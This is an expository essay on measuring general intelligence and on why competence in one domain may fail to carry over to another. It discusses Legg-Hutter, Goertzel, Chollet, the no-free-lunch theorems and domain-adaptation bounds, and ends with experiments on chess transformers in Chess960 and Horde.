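Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, started from how hard it is to bring about a particular outcome. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, assumes that we know which outcomes an agent prefers and how many are possible. We count the outcomes at least as good as the one it achieved and divide by the total. The smaller the fraction, the smaller the target it hit, and we can express this in bits:

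optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

If Deep Blue finds the best of 40 legal moves, it has hit a target of one in 40, which is worth 5.3 bits. Landing only among the ten best is worth 2 bits. A program that moved at random would average about 1.3 bits.

A reader objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely things. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with the number of bits in some arbitrary domain. The next day he defined it as efficient cross-domain optimisation. We could write this as:

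intelligence = optimisation power across domains ÷ resources used

The resources can include optimisation that someone else had already put into the system. This measure is a general method rather than a complete formula, because it doesn't specify how to combine the bits from chess with the bits from cooking. It has no equivalent of the weights that Legg and Hutter use for this purpose.

Deep Blue lacks breadth because all its bits come from one domain, and it also looks inefficient. It needed 480 special chips to beat Garry Kasparov by one point. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on Deep Blue, modern programs play much better chess with much less computing power. A chess program can therefore be far more efficient than Deep Blue without being any broader, and it isn't clear how much efficiency should make up for a lack of breadth.

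If a measure of intelligence counts earlier optimisation, it must include hundreds of millions of years of evolution for Kasparov as well as years of engineering for Deep Blue. That evolution seems to have shaped a great many abilities without any selection for chess, so the measure would have to divide the optimisation among domains as well as its benefits.

Legg and Hutter thought it was a mistake to include resources in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain wouldn't lead us to call it more intelligent. They still wanted AI researchers to look for efficient algorithms, but they considered efficiency a separate virtue. A comment on Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, makes a related objection. Using resources means giving something up only if the agent could have used them for something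 else it wanted, so it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent pursues all its goals together.

The rat is a convincing example of what an agent can do, but it is less convincing on how the agent does it or whether it could do more with a bigger brain.

### Weights for the world an agent lives in

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", thought Legg and Hutter's measure was too remote from real minds. People and practical AI systems combine some universality with some specialisation for particular environments and goals, and Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, wanted measures that reflected both. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real intelligence with limited resources will combine the two, with some structures that reflect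 the tasks and environments it was created for. A measure that ignores those tasks and environments will miss much of what the intelligence is good at.

Goertzel kept the weighted sum but let the user choose the weights. He calls the result *pragmatic general intelligence*, and restates it in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021):

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ × V(π, μ, g, T)

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal g in that environment. T is a period of time, and τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that period and 0 if it doesn't. Two seconds, for example, is too short to judge a game of chess. V is how well the agent is expected to achieve the goal in that time. The sum runs over every combination of environment, goal and period.

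The choice of weights determines which toy agent scores higher. A chess club might give chess 70% of the weight and the other environments 10% each, in which case the specialist wins by 0.73 to 0.6. An office might give chess 10% and the others 30% each, in which case the generalist wins by 0.6 to 0.19. Deep Blue therefore has very high pragmatic general intelligence relative to the 1997 rematch and very little relative to everyday situations. Some people will find such a relative measure unhelpful, but it does make clear that the score depends on how the environments are weighted.

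Goertzel's *efficient* version divides each achievement by the computing resources it used. If the generalist needs ten times as much computing as the specialist, the specialist scores higher even for the office, with 0.19 per unit of computing to the generalist's 0.06. Anyone who found the rat example convincing will object to this result, because the specialist is still nearly useless in three of the four environments.

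Neither of these totals measures breadth directly, because an agent can get a high one by being superb at a few heavily weighted things. Goertzel therefore defines *intellectual breadth* separately. He divides the agent's weighted success in each context by its total success, which gives a set of shares that add up to 1, and takes their *entropy*, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread:

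breadth = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share from one context. With equal weights and equal resources, the toy generalist gets a quarter of its success from each environment, for a breadth of 2 bits, the maximum for four contexts. The specialist gets 77% of its success from chess and has a breadth of 1.15 bits. A program that could do nothing but play chess would have a breadth of zero.

But an agent that scored 0.1 in all four environments would also have a breadth of 2 bits, because its scores would be equal. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* accepts this, describing breadth as largely independent of capability. A bigger worry is that the measured breadth depends on what counts as one context. If we treat chess against each of 1,000 opponents as a separate context, a program that beats all of them equally well has a breadth of about 10 bits.

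### Measuring performance and measuring learning

Universal intelligence and pragmatic general intelligence both measure performance, and neither requires the agent to learn. Learning helps an agent score well, since it doesn't know in advance which environment it will meet, and Legg and Hutter note that agents that learn quickly from little data do better on their measure. They also discuss an imaginary machine that consists of a gigantic table of prepared responses, which the philosopher Ned Block used to argue that good behaviour does not prove intelligence. They answer that if the table really works in a huge range of environments, it is intelligent by their definition, and they "simply do not care" how it does so.

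Chollet does care. He argues that measuring skill alone lets developers buy a high score with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, and that neither shows much about the system's own ability to generalise. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. For one task and one course of training, the core of his formula is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

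*Priors* are the part of a good solution that the system starts with. *Experience* is the relevant information it takes in during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the part of the solution that the training doesn't supply. It would be zero for a task such as tic-tac-toe if the system had seen every position and its right move. All three are fractions of the information in the shortest adequate solution, so they rely on Kolmogorov complexity and, like Υ, can't be computed. Chollet then averages over possible courses of training and over the tasks in the range, giving more weight to the tasks that matter more. A task adds nothing if the system never reaches the required level of skill.

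Suppose two programs reach the same chess rating on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Each program's score is that difficulty divided by the share of the solution it had at the start or got from training. The first starts with 90% of the solution and gets the other 10% from training, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. The second starts with 10%, gets 15% from training and works out the rest, so it scores 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2. By this measure, the second program is four times as intelligent, even though the two play equally well.

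Deep Blue started with all of the solution it would ever have. With priors of 1 and no experience, it would score 0.5 for chess in this toy example. If the range has 1,000 equally important tasks and Deep Blue can only play chess, its average score is 0.0005. A system that learned all 1,000 tasks as efficiently as the second program would average 2.

A measure that counts only how much a system improves with practice would give Deep Blue a score of zero, even at chess. Unless its engineers changed it, Deep Blue would have played its thousandth game with the same evaluation function as its first. A much better evaluation function would raise its chess rating but not this score. Chollet regards a chess program as the product of a process of intelligence that took place in its engineers.

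Yudkowsky now also emphasises learning. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares compare two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on her three routes, and so score higher on a test of them. Beth will do better on any other journey, and could use what she knows to avoid traffic or design the streets of another town.

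A performance measure could distinguish Alice from Beth if it included enough unfamiliar journeys. So in practice, the two kinds of measure differ most when the tester can't think of many new tasks, or when the developers have already anticipated them. Chollet built his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, around assumptions close to those people are born with, so that humans and machines would start with similar prior knowledge.

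### Whose weights?

Each of these measures requires someone to decide which domains count and how much. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think any such decision would be arbitrary. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they ask the reader to imagine sorting all cognitive work into types, giving each type a weight, testing a system on all of them and combining the results. One way of doing this might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be another, about as plausible, that gave it a very different number.

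These theorists accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, and describe it much as Legg and Hutter do, but they deny that it can be measured on a single scale. They think using humans as the standard doesn't help, because it defines generality as whatever humans happen to be good at.

Legg and Hutter's weights are partly arbitrary, because they depend on the choice of reference machine and on the decision to favour simple environments. Legg and Hutter could still say that the weights come from the theory of computation and not from any species or culture. The user chooses the weights in Goertzel's version and the range of tasks in Chollet's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel seem to be right, at least, that there is no uniquely correct number.

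The choice of weights matters more for some comparisons than for others. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it scores higher under any set of positive weights. Kasparov doesn't meet that condition against Deep Blue, because he lost their 1997 match. To see how heavily the weights would have to favor chess to put Deep Blue ahead, suppose each player's chess score is their share of the points in that match, 0.58 for Deep Blue and 0.42 for Kasparov. Suppose also that Kasparov would score 0.5 in every other environment and Deep Blue zero. Deep Blue then comes out ahead only if chess has more than three quarters of the total weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

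In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no mature formal theory of generality, and that they can't quantify environments and challenges well enough to supply one. They still think it is easy to see that humans are more general than fruit flies. A peregrine falcon would drown in the deep sea and a sperm whale can't fly, but humans have built machines that go faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale, though evolution prepared humans for neither. The algorithms behind the Go program AlphaGo were also somewhat more general than Deep Blue, because versions of them, though still unable to fetch milk, could learn chess and Atari games.

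Other comparisons are harder than these. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) mentions the old argument over whether cats or dogs are smarter, which animal psychology has no clear way to settle. Each animal is better at some things and has some ability at the others, so modest changes to the weights could reverse the result. Comparisons between modern AI systems will often resemble this one more than the comparison between Kasparov and Deep Blue.

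Another way to measure breadth is to look at which problems a system fails on rather than at its average score. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) calls a system general if it reliably solves easy problems and fails only at hard ones. An ordinary pocket calculator is general at multiplication because it fails only when numbers are too long for its display. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not be general, however many digits it could handle. Deep Blue is clearly a specialist by this standard, because it could play chess better than any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe, a far easier game.

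This avoids having to decide how much chess is worth compared with cooking, but it requires a scale of difficulty. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo derive the scale from the test results: a problem is hard if only the more able systems solve it, and a system is able if it solves hard problems, so they estimate both together. The scale therefore depends on who takes the test. Recognising a chess piece would count as easy if most of the test-takers were human, and as very hard if most were computers from 1997. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to keep failing at tasks that look obvious to people, and argue that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. The choice of problems matters as much as the choice of test-takers. On a test made up only of chess positions, Deep Blue would solve the easy ones, miss a few of the hardest and appear perfectly general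 on this measure.

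## Why fitting one domain can cost competence in another

A measure of breadth lets us calculate how narrow a system is, but it doesn't explain why skill in one domain should come with weakness in another. For Deep Blue, much of the reason is that its circuits were wired for chess. A system that learned from examples may have no such wiring, so theorists have looked for results that hold for any learner. These results are useful, but people often draw conclusions from them that the proofs don't support.

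### The no-free-lunch theorems

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares how well any two learning programs, trained on the same examples, answer questions about cases they haven't seen. Loosely speaking, across all possible problems, there are "as many" on which program A does better as there are on which program B does better. This is true even if program A tests several learning methods on held-back examples and uses the one that did best, while program B uses the one that did worst.

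Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the same thing for search methods, which look for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. Averaged over all possible problems, every method performs equally well, including random search. A method that beats random search on some problems must therefore do worse, on average, on the rest. These are the *no-free-lunch theorems*.

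We can prove a tiny version by listing every case. Take three chess endings, A, B and C, each of which is either a win or a draw for White. A learner knows that A and B are wins and has to guess C. Only two sets of answers fit what it knows:

- A is a win, B is a win and C is a win.
- A is a win, B is a win and C is a draw.

If we count these two cases equally, guessing "win" and guessing "draw" are each right half the time. Studying A and B more cleverly can't help, because they are the same in both cases.

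With a fourth ending, D, there are four cases. The table shows how many of the two unseen endings each learner gets right.

| C | D | Learner that guesses "win" for both | Learner that guesses "draw" for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| win | win | 2 | 0 |
| win | draw | 1 | 1 |
| draw | win | 1 | 1 |
| draw | draw | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 out of 8 | 4 out of 8 |

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by the same kind of counting. In its example, an unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and we see it leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three observations. Exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0, so this count doesn't favor the answer most people would guess, which is that 0 also stays unchanged.

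A method can therefore do well only if it suits the problems it meets, or in Wolpert and Macready's terms, if it is "aligned" with them. Deep Blue's habit of trying pawn takes queen first, for example, suits ordinary chess but not the version where players try to lose their pieces. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover this case, because Wolpert and Macready leave out branch-and-bound methods, close relatives of alpha-beta pruning.)

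Under the theorems, a strong chess player can still be a good cook. In the table, the learner that guesses "win" for both endings does well in the top row and badly in the bottom row, but the bad result doesn't matter if the bottom row never comes up. Nearly all the problems in the theorems' average are patternless, like a list of coin tosses. A learner could do badly only on those problems and still do well in every domain that anybody cares about.

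### Are real problems like that?

The standard reply to the no free lunch theorems is that real problems aren't spread evenly across all the possible ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives the example of a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years. If every sequence of colours were equally likely, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this reply on data in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They found that the correct answers in real datasets can usually be compressed a great deal, which is almost never possible with random answers. They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. GPT-3, a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text), strongly favoured number sequences that a short formula can produce, and even networks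 with random, untrained weights showed some of this bias. The researchers also rearranged tables of data about things like flight delays and clicks on advertisements into images, and gave them to networks designed for vision. The images didn't depict anything, but the networks still learned to predict the answers well.

This is good evidence that one learning method can suit many domains, but not that one trained system can, because the researchers trained a separate network on each table. A network trained on flight delays would presumably have been useless for predicting clicks.

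Wolpert never claimed that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) objects that the uneven distribution of real problems doesn't by itself justify preferring one method, because every method ties again if we average over all uneven distributions. Anyone who prefers one method needs a reason to think that it suits the distribution we actually face. Goldblum and colleagues offer such a reason by finding the same preference for simplicity in the data and in the networks. I find this a convincing explanation of why current methods work, but it relies on past datasets being a good guide to future ones.

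Ebtekar and colleagues show that past success can't be the ultimate justification for expecting future success. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that answers every number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range. Every day a number comes up, and only creatures that answer with the same number survive. After 4, 8 and 11 have come up, all the survivors answer those three correctly. If the original population contained every possible rule equally often, only one in 19 of these survivors will get the next new number right, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new numbers only if simple rules were more common to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real evolution, because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones.

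Their own solution is to favour short programs, including programs that can look up everything the learner already has access to. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence relies on a similar preference. Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that general intelligence would be impossible if every output were equally likely, but the idea makes sense if short programs are favoured.

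Ebtekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much better a specialist can predict than an ideal general predictor of this kind. The specialist's total advantage is at most the information about the data that its program contains and the general predictor lacks, plus a constant. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the specialist's advantage over a million predictions is at most about 1,000 bits, or an average of a thousandth of a bit per prediction. But the ideal predictor is uncomputable, and a real learner with limited time may never catch up with the specialist.

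### A ceiling on error in a new domain

The no-free-lunch theorems concern every possible problem, but somebody who wants to use a trained system elsewhere usually has one new domain in mind. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that was trained on one group of people's email and now has to work for somebody else.

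They define a domain more narrowly than we have so far, as a set of inputs, how often each one occurs and the correct answer for each. A *rule* gives every input one of two answers, such as spam or not spam, and its error is how often it is wrong. They then prove an upper limit:

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + ½ × divergence + λ

- *Error in the old domain* is how often the trained rule is wrong where it learned.
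- *Divergence* measures how differently the inputs are distributed. Take any two rules that the learner could have chosen and compare how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any such pair produces, so it runs from 0 to 2.
- *λ*, lambda, is the error of the best single rule for both domains. It is that rule's error in the old domain plus its error in the new one, and the best rule is the one with the smallest total.

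Suppose the spam filter is wrong about 2% of its old users' messages, the divergence is 0.4 and λ is 0.03. The limit is 0.02 + 0.4/2 + 0.03 = 0.25, so the filter will be wrong about at most a quarter of the new user's messages.

Suppose the best shared rule is wrong on 1% of messages in the old domain and 2% in the new one. In the old domain, the filter and the shared rule can disagree on at most 3% of messages, because one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. With a divergence of 0.4, moving to the new domain can raise their disagreement by at most 20 percentage points, to 23%. Even if the filter is wrong every time they disagree and every time the shared rule is wrong, its error in the new domain is at most 25%.

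If the divergence is 1.6 instead, the limit becomes 0.02 + 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.85. The filter's error might then be 85%, or it might still be 2% if, for example, the filter relies on a phrase that spammers use everywhere. An upper limit allows performance to fall but doesn't predict that it will. A limit of 85% is also close to useless, because tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time.

Ben-David and colleagues describe how to estimate the divergence by mixing equal numbers of messages from the two domains, removing the answers and training a second program to identify which domain each message came from. If the best program of a suitable kind misclassifies 40% of the messages from each domain, the divergence is 0.4. If it misclassifies only 10%, the divergence is 1.6. The estimate is approximate because nobody can be sure of finding the best program, and the limit also needs an allowance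 for sample size.

Giving the learner a richer set of rules to choose from can lower λ, because the set may contain a better shared rule. It can also raise the divergence, because the set contains more pairs of rules, and one of these pairs may disagree much more in one domain than in the other. For a very flexible learner, such as a large neural network, the limit may be useless even if λ is tiny, because the divergence is large.

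### What the new inputs can't reveal

Calculating λ, the lowest combined error rate that any single rule can achieve across the two domains, requires the correct answers in the new domain, so examples without those answers are not enough. Suppose a chess program has learned to judge whether positions are good or bad for White, and now meets the same positions in a game where every judgement is reversed. The divergence is zero because the positions are the same, but a rule that was wrong 2% of the time is now wrong 98% of the time. The two error rates add up to 1 for any rule, so λ is 1 and the limit on error in the new domain guarantees nothing.

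Engineers sometimes try to make two domains look alike by training a network to ignore whatever distinguishes them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that this won't help if no single rule works well in both domains. The network may also learn to ignore differences it needs to get the answers right.

A learner can fail in a new domain even if the correct answers stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, without examples with correct answers from the new domain, no method can guarantee success unless the inputs are also similar and some available rule works well in both domains. A common remedy is to give more weight to the old examples that look most like the new inputs. The paper shows that this can greatly improve the results in one case and ruin them in another, even though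 the learner can't use the inputs it receives to tell the two cases apart.

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the limit without removing λ. It shows that with a different training objective, the error in the old domain no longer has to appear as a separate term. The paper measures the difference in inputs slightly differently, but if that difference still added 0.2 or 0.8 in the spam example, the limit would fall from 0.25 to about 0.23 or from 0.85 to about 0.83, respectively. The improvement makes little difference when the domains are far apart.

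Stavropoulos also works on learners that compare the new inputs with the old ones and either produce a rule with a guarantee or refuse to answer. This ability would be valuable to a chess program facing strange positions, and Deep Blue had nothing like it. But such a learner must accept if the inputs have the same distribution as before, so it would accept the reversed chess game. The guarantee would still hold, because it includes λ, but would be worthless there.

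Answered examples from the new domain help much more. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner that trains on a weighted mix of old and new examples. In the case with a divergence of 1.6, the difference between domains adds 0.8 + 0.03 = 0.83 to the limit if the learner uses only old examples. Giving half the weight to new examples halves this to 0.415. A few new examples can be misleading, however, so the best weight depends on how many there are. A person who takes up a new game starts getting such examples with the first move, while Deep Blue depended on its engineers to provide them.

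### When many rules fit equally well

Sometimes a learner could have found a rule that works in both domains, but it learns a different one that looks just as good in training. For example, a program learning the video game Pong might track the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two usually move together. As long as they do, scores in the training domain can't distinguish this rule from the intended one.

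D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*. A training process is underspecified if it could return many rules that do about equally well on fresh examples from the training domain. Nothing in the process favors the rule that will work elsewhere, so which one it returns depends on small accidents.

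D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Suppose the growth rate is 0.1 a day. This fits a disease with β = 0.2 that lasts 10 days, since 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. It also fits one with β = 0.6 that lasts two days, since 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The early data look the same, but the standard formula for the peak gives about 15% of the population infected at once for the longer disease and 1.5% for the shorter one. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs whose peaks were even further apart. Which pair the program returned depended on the value of D where it started its search.

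They then trained 50 image-recognition networks that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, distorted versions, and photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Spread between networks (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
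| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Unusual settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but the spread of their scores was more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs was little or no guide to its score on distorted ones, so no one could have picked out beforehand the networks that handled distortion better.

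Still, the seed explains only a small part of the fall. Pixelation lowered the average network's score by 56 points, and a typical network's drop was within two or three points of that average. Either no rule that this kind of network can learn from these photographs works well on pixelated ones, or such rules exist but training rarely produces them. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. A larger network that had first trained on many more images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated photographs, so the fall doesn't depend on the task alone. That network's results also varied more between runs on the distorted photographs than on ordinary ones.

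The same thing happened with medical images. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability clearly differed on images from a fifth type.

A conflict between domains is a different problem from underspecification, where several rules score equally well in training. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were informative in the training images, so a rule that ignored them would have scored worse there. Choosing more carefully among equally good rules can't solve that problem. The developers would have to change the images or accept a lower score in training.

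If neural networks prefer simple rules, that preference can sometimes lead them to the wrong one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares language models that write out all their reasoning in one long text with models that handle each subproblem separately. With enough data, both do equally well in the training domain, but outside it the models that work from the whole text are more likely to go wrong, because the extra material can make a wrong rule simpler to describe than the intended one.

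### What the mathematics leaves out

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines two kinds of departure from a training domain. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input doesn't, as when a chess program meets an unfamiliar position under the usual rules. In *semantic shift*, the relationship between inputs and answers changes, whether or not the inputs do, as when the program is told to lose on purpose. Chess960 is mostly covariate shift, with some semantic shift where castling affects which move is best. Ben-David and colleagues' limit covers all of these cases if we turn chess into questions with two answers, such as whether a given move is good.

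Even in chess, the limit applies to single moves, not whole games. A program that makes a bad move 2% of the time has about a 55% chance of making at least one in 40 moves, if its mistakes are independent. At 25%, it is almost certain to make one. Mistakes in a real game aren't independent, because each move changes the positions that come next. Ben-David and colleagues assume that the distribution of inputs doesn't depend on the program, but in chess it partly does, because a program that misjudges an odd position may steer into an even odder one.

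The theory doesn't apply to Deep Blue and driving, because it requires both domains to have the same set of possible inputs and the same two possible answers. Deep Blue could not take in a view of a road or output a steering command. We can't calculate a divergence between chess and driving for Deep Blue, or say that its error rises to 85% or any other figure, because it gives no answers about driving that could be right or wrong.

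A modern system that accepts images and text can process both a chess diagram and a photograph of a road, so the formula applies to it when the questions have two possible answers. But even a crude program can tell chess diagrams from road photographs. If the system's possible rules are varied enough to make that distinction, the divergence is close to 2. Half of that is about 1, so the formula doesn't rule out the system being wrong about the road photographs nearly every time, however well it plays chess.

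## Experiments with unfamiliar chess positions and variants

Nobody tested Deep Blue with a shuffled back rank, but researchers have run such tests on neural networks that learned chess from examples. They can keep the board and the moves of the pieces the same and vary only how unusual the position is. That makes a decline in performance much easier to measure than it would be between chess and an unrelated task such as cooking.

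Most of these tests report an *Elo rating*, a number for playing strength computed from results against rated opponents. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points is worth 64% and a lead of 400 is worth 91%.

### A network that plays without looking ahead

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish, the strongest chess program, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates from the position and move. To choose a move,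 their program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

The largest network, with 270 million adjustable numbers or *parameters*, reached a rating of 2895 against people in blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles, although only about 1% started from a position in its training data. A network like this therefore has little trouble with new positions, provided they resemble those from ordinary games.

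Chess960 was harder. The researchers tested their smallest network, which had 9 million parameters and a blitz rating of 2054 against other programs, and its rating at Chess960 was only 1539. If both ratings were on one scale, the 515-point gap would mean that a player as strong as the network was at Chess960 could expect to score 5% of the points against the network at ordinary chess.

The two ratings are not on the same scale, because Lichess rates each variant separately. Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. The largest network was rated 2895 against people but 2299 against programs, a difference of almost 600 points at the same game. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions while programs play on, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The small network faced programs in both games, so its drop at Chess960 is probably real, but the figure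 of 515 points is rough.

The program supplied the list of legal moves in this experiment, so it did not test whether the network had learned the rules. When the researchers let a network of this type choose from every conceivable move, it picked a legal one on only 0.5% of ordinary test boards. Its training had included no illegal moves, so it had not learned to give them low scores. Another version, trained to name Stockfish's best move directly, picked a legal one 99.5% of the time. A program can evidently play strong chess without having learned which moves are legal if something else enforces the rules, as the wiring did in Deep Blue.

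### Keeping the rules on strange boards

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested whether a network follows the rules separately from how well it plays. They trained a 270-million-parameter network on almost the same data to predict Stockfish's best move, without restricting it to legal moves.

Mészáros and colleagues also removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of a game, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions occur in real games because a pawn that reaches the far end of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen, so White sometimes has two or three queens. They made up only about 0.4% of the data. Removing them let the researchers be sure that the network had never been trained on such a position, whereas nobody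 outside the company that makes a commercial language model can be sure what that model was not trained on.

| Test boards | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of the familiar kind | 100% | 70.5% |
| Game positions of the familiar kind | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
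| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network made only four illegal moves on the 1,000 puzzles of the removed kinds, all of them moves of a *pinned* piece, one that shields its own king from attack. A pinned piece was on the board in 342 puzzles, so the network had mostly learned that rule too.

The right-hand column is harder to interpret because a puzzle normally has one good move, while an opening position has several, so a network can disagree with Stockfish there and still play well. The network's actual moves are more informative. Chess960 has 959 starting positions besides the usual one, and in 695 of them the network opened by moving either the third or fourth pawn from White's left two squares forward. Stockfish did so in only 267 and spread its choices much more widely. The network seems to have kept opening habits that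 suit the normal arrangement of pieces, with limited adjustment for the different pieces behind the pawns.

In the last row, White has two to four rooks and up to 15 knights against a king. The network made a legal move on nine boards out of ten, but its move was among Stockfish's ten best on only 14% of the boards. Being able to move the pieces legally evidently didn't help it choose good moves in these positions.

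### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then entered the network in separate tournaments of standard chess, Chess960 and Horde against five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 500 games for each player.

In *Horde*, White has 36 pawns and nothing else, while Black has the usual pieces. White wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture all of White's pieces because White has no king. Standard Stockfish can't play Horde because it is designed to win by checkmate, which Black cannot do. The researchers had to replace it with Fairy-Stockfish, a version that people have adapted to chess variants.

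| Game | Legal moves | Place among six | Share of points | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 3rd | 61% | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 36% | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 15% | 1178 |

If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one illegal move over 40 moves would be about 3% in standard chess, 23% in Chess960 and 81% in Horde.

The network still won 76 of its 500 games of Horde, 31 as White and 45 as Black, without being told the new goal. (The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins with Black, but its table of results gives it as the total.) As Black it had a familiar set of pieces, and its habit of capturing pieces, which is usually good in ordinary chess, is also what Horde rewards. In the variant where players try to lose their pieces, the same habit would presumably have been disastrous. Some of what looks like adaptation to a new goal may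 therefore just be overlap between the new goal and the old one.

Stockfish is much stronger than the network at chess, but it could not play Horde, which has a different goal, until programmers modified it. The network could play Horde without changes, but it played badly.

### Engines and people as opponents

The Lichess ratings do not fit the tournament results. The network fell from third place in the standard chess tournament to fifth in the Chess960 tournament, but its Lichess rating was slightly higher at Chess960. In the tournaments, it was 115 points above the middle version of Stockfish at standard chess and 124 points below it at Chess960, so its expected score against that version fell from about two thirds of the points to about one third.

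Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 also deprives people of the memorised openings they rely on heavily, while Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position. Ratings don't change if all the players get worse by the same amount.

This is plausible, but the Lichess figures are weak evidence for it. The network could not choose its opponents. They were human in 14% of its standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and its opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Each rating is based on 100 games. The network drew 41% of its standard games and 14% of its Chess960 games. Its input contains only the current board, so it can't detect when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw. This may have lowered its standard rating.

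An opponent that works out each position afresh is probably the better test of how much competence depends on familiar positions. Against such an opponent, the network played clearly worse at Chess960 than at standard chess, as did the smaller network that Ruoss and colleagues tested against programs.

### Losing track of the board

Mészáros and colleagues gave their network the full position before every move. Other networks receive only the list of moves so far and must infer where the pieces are. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 such networks, some on games by people or engines and some on random legal games. Those trained on the most data made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in games like the ones they were trained on.

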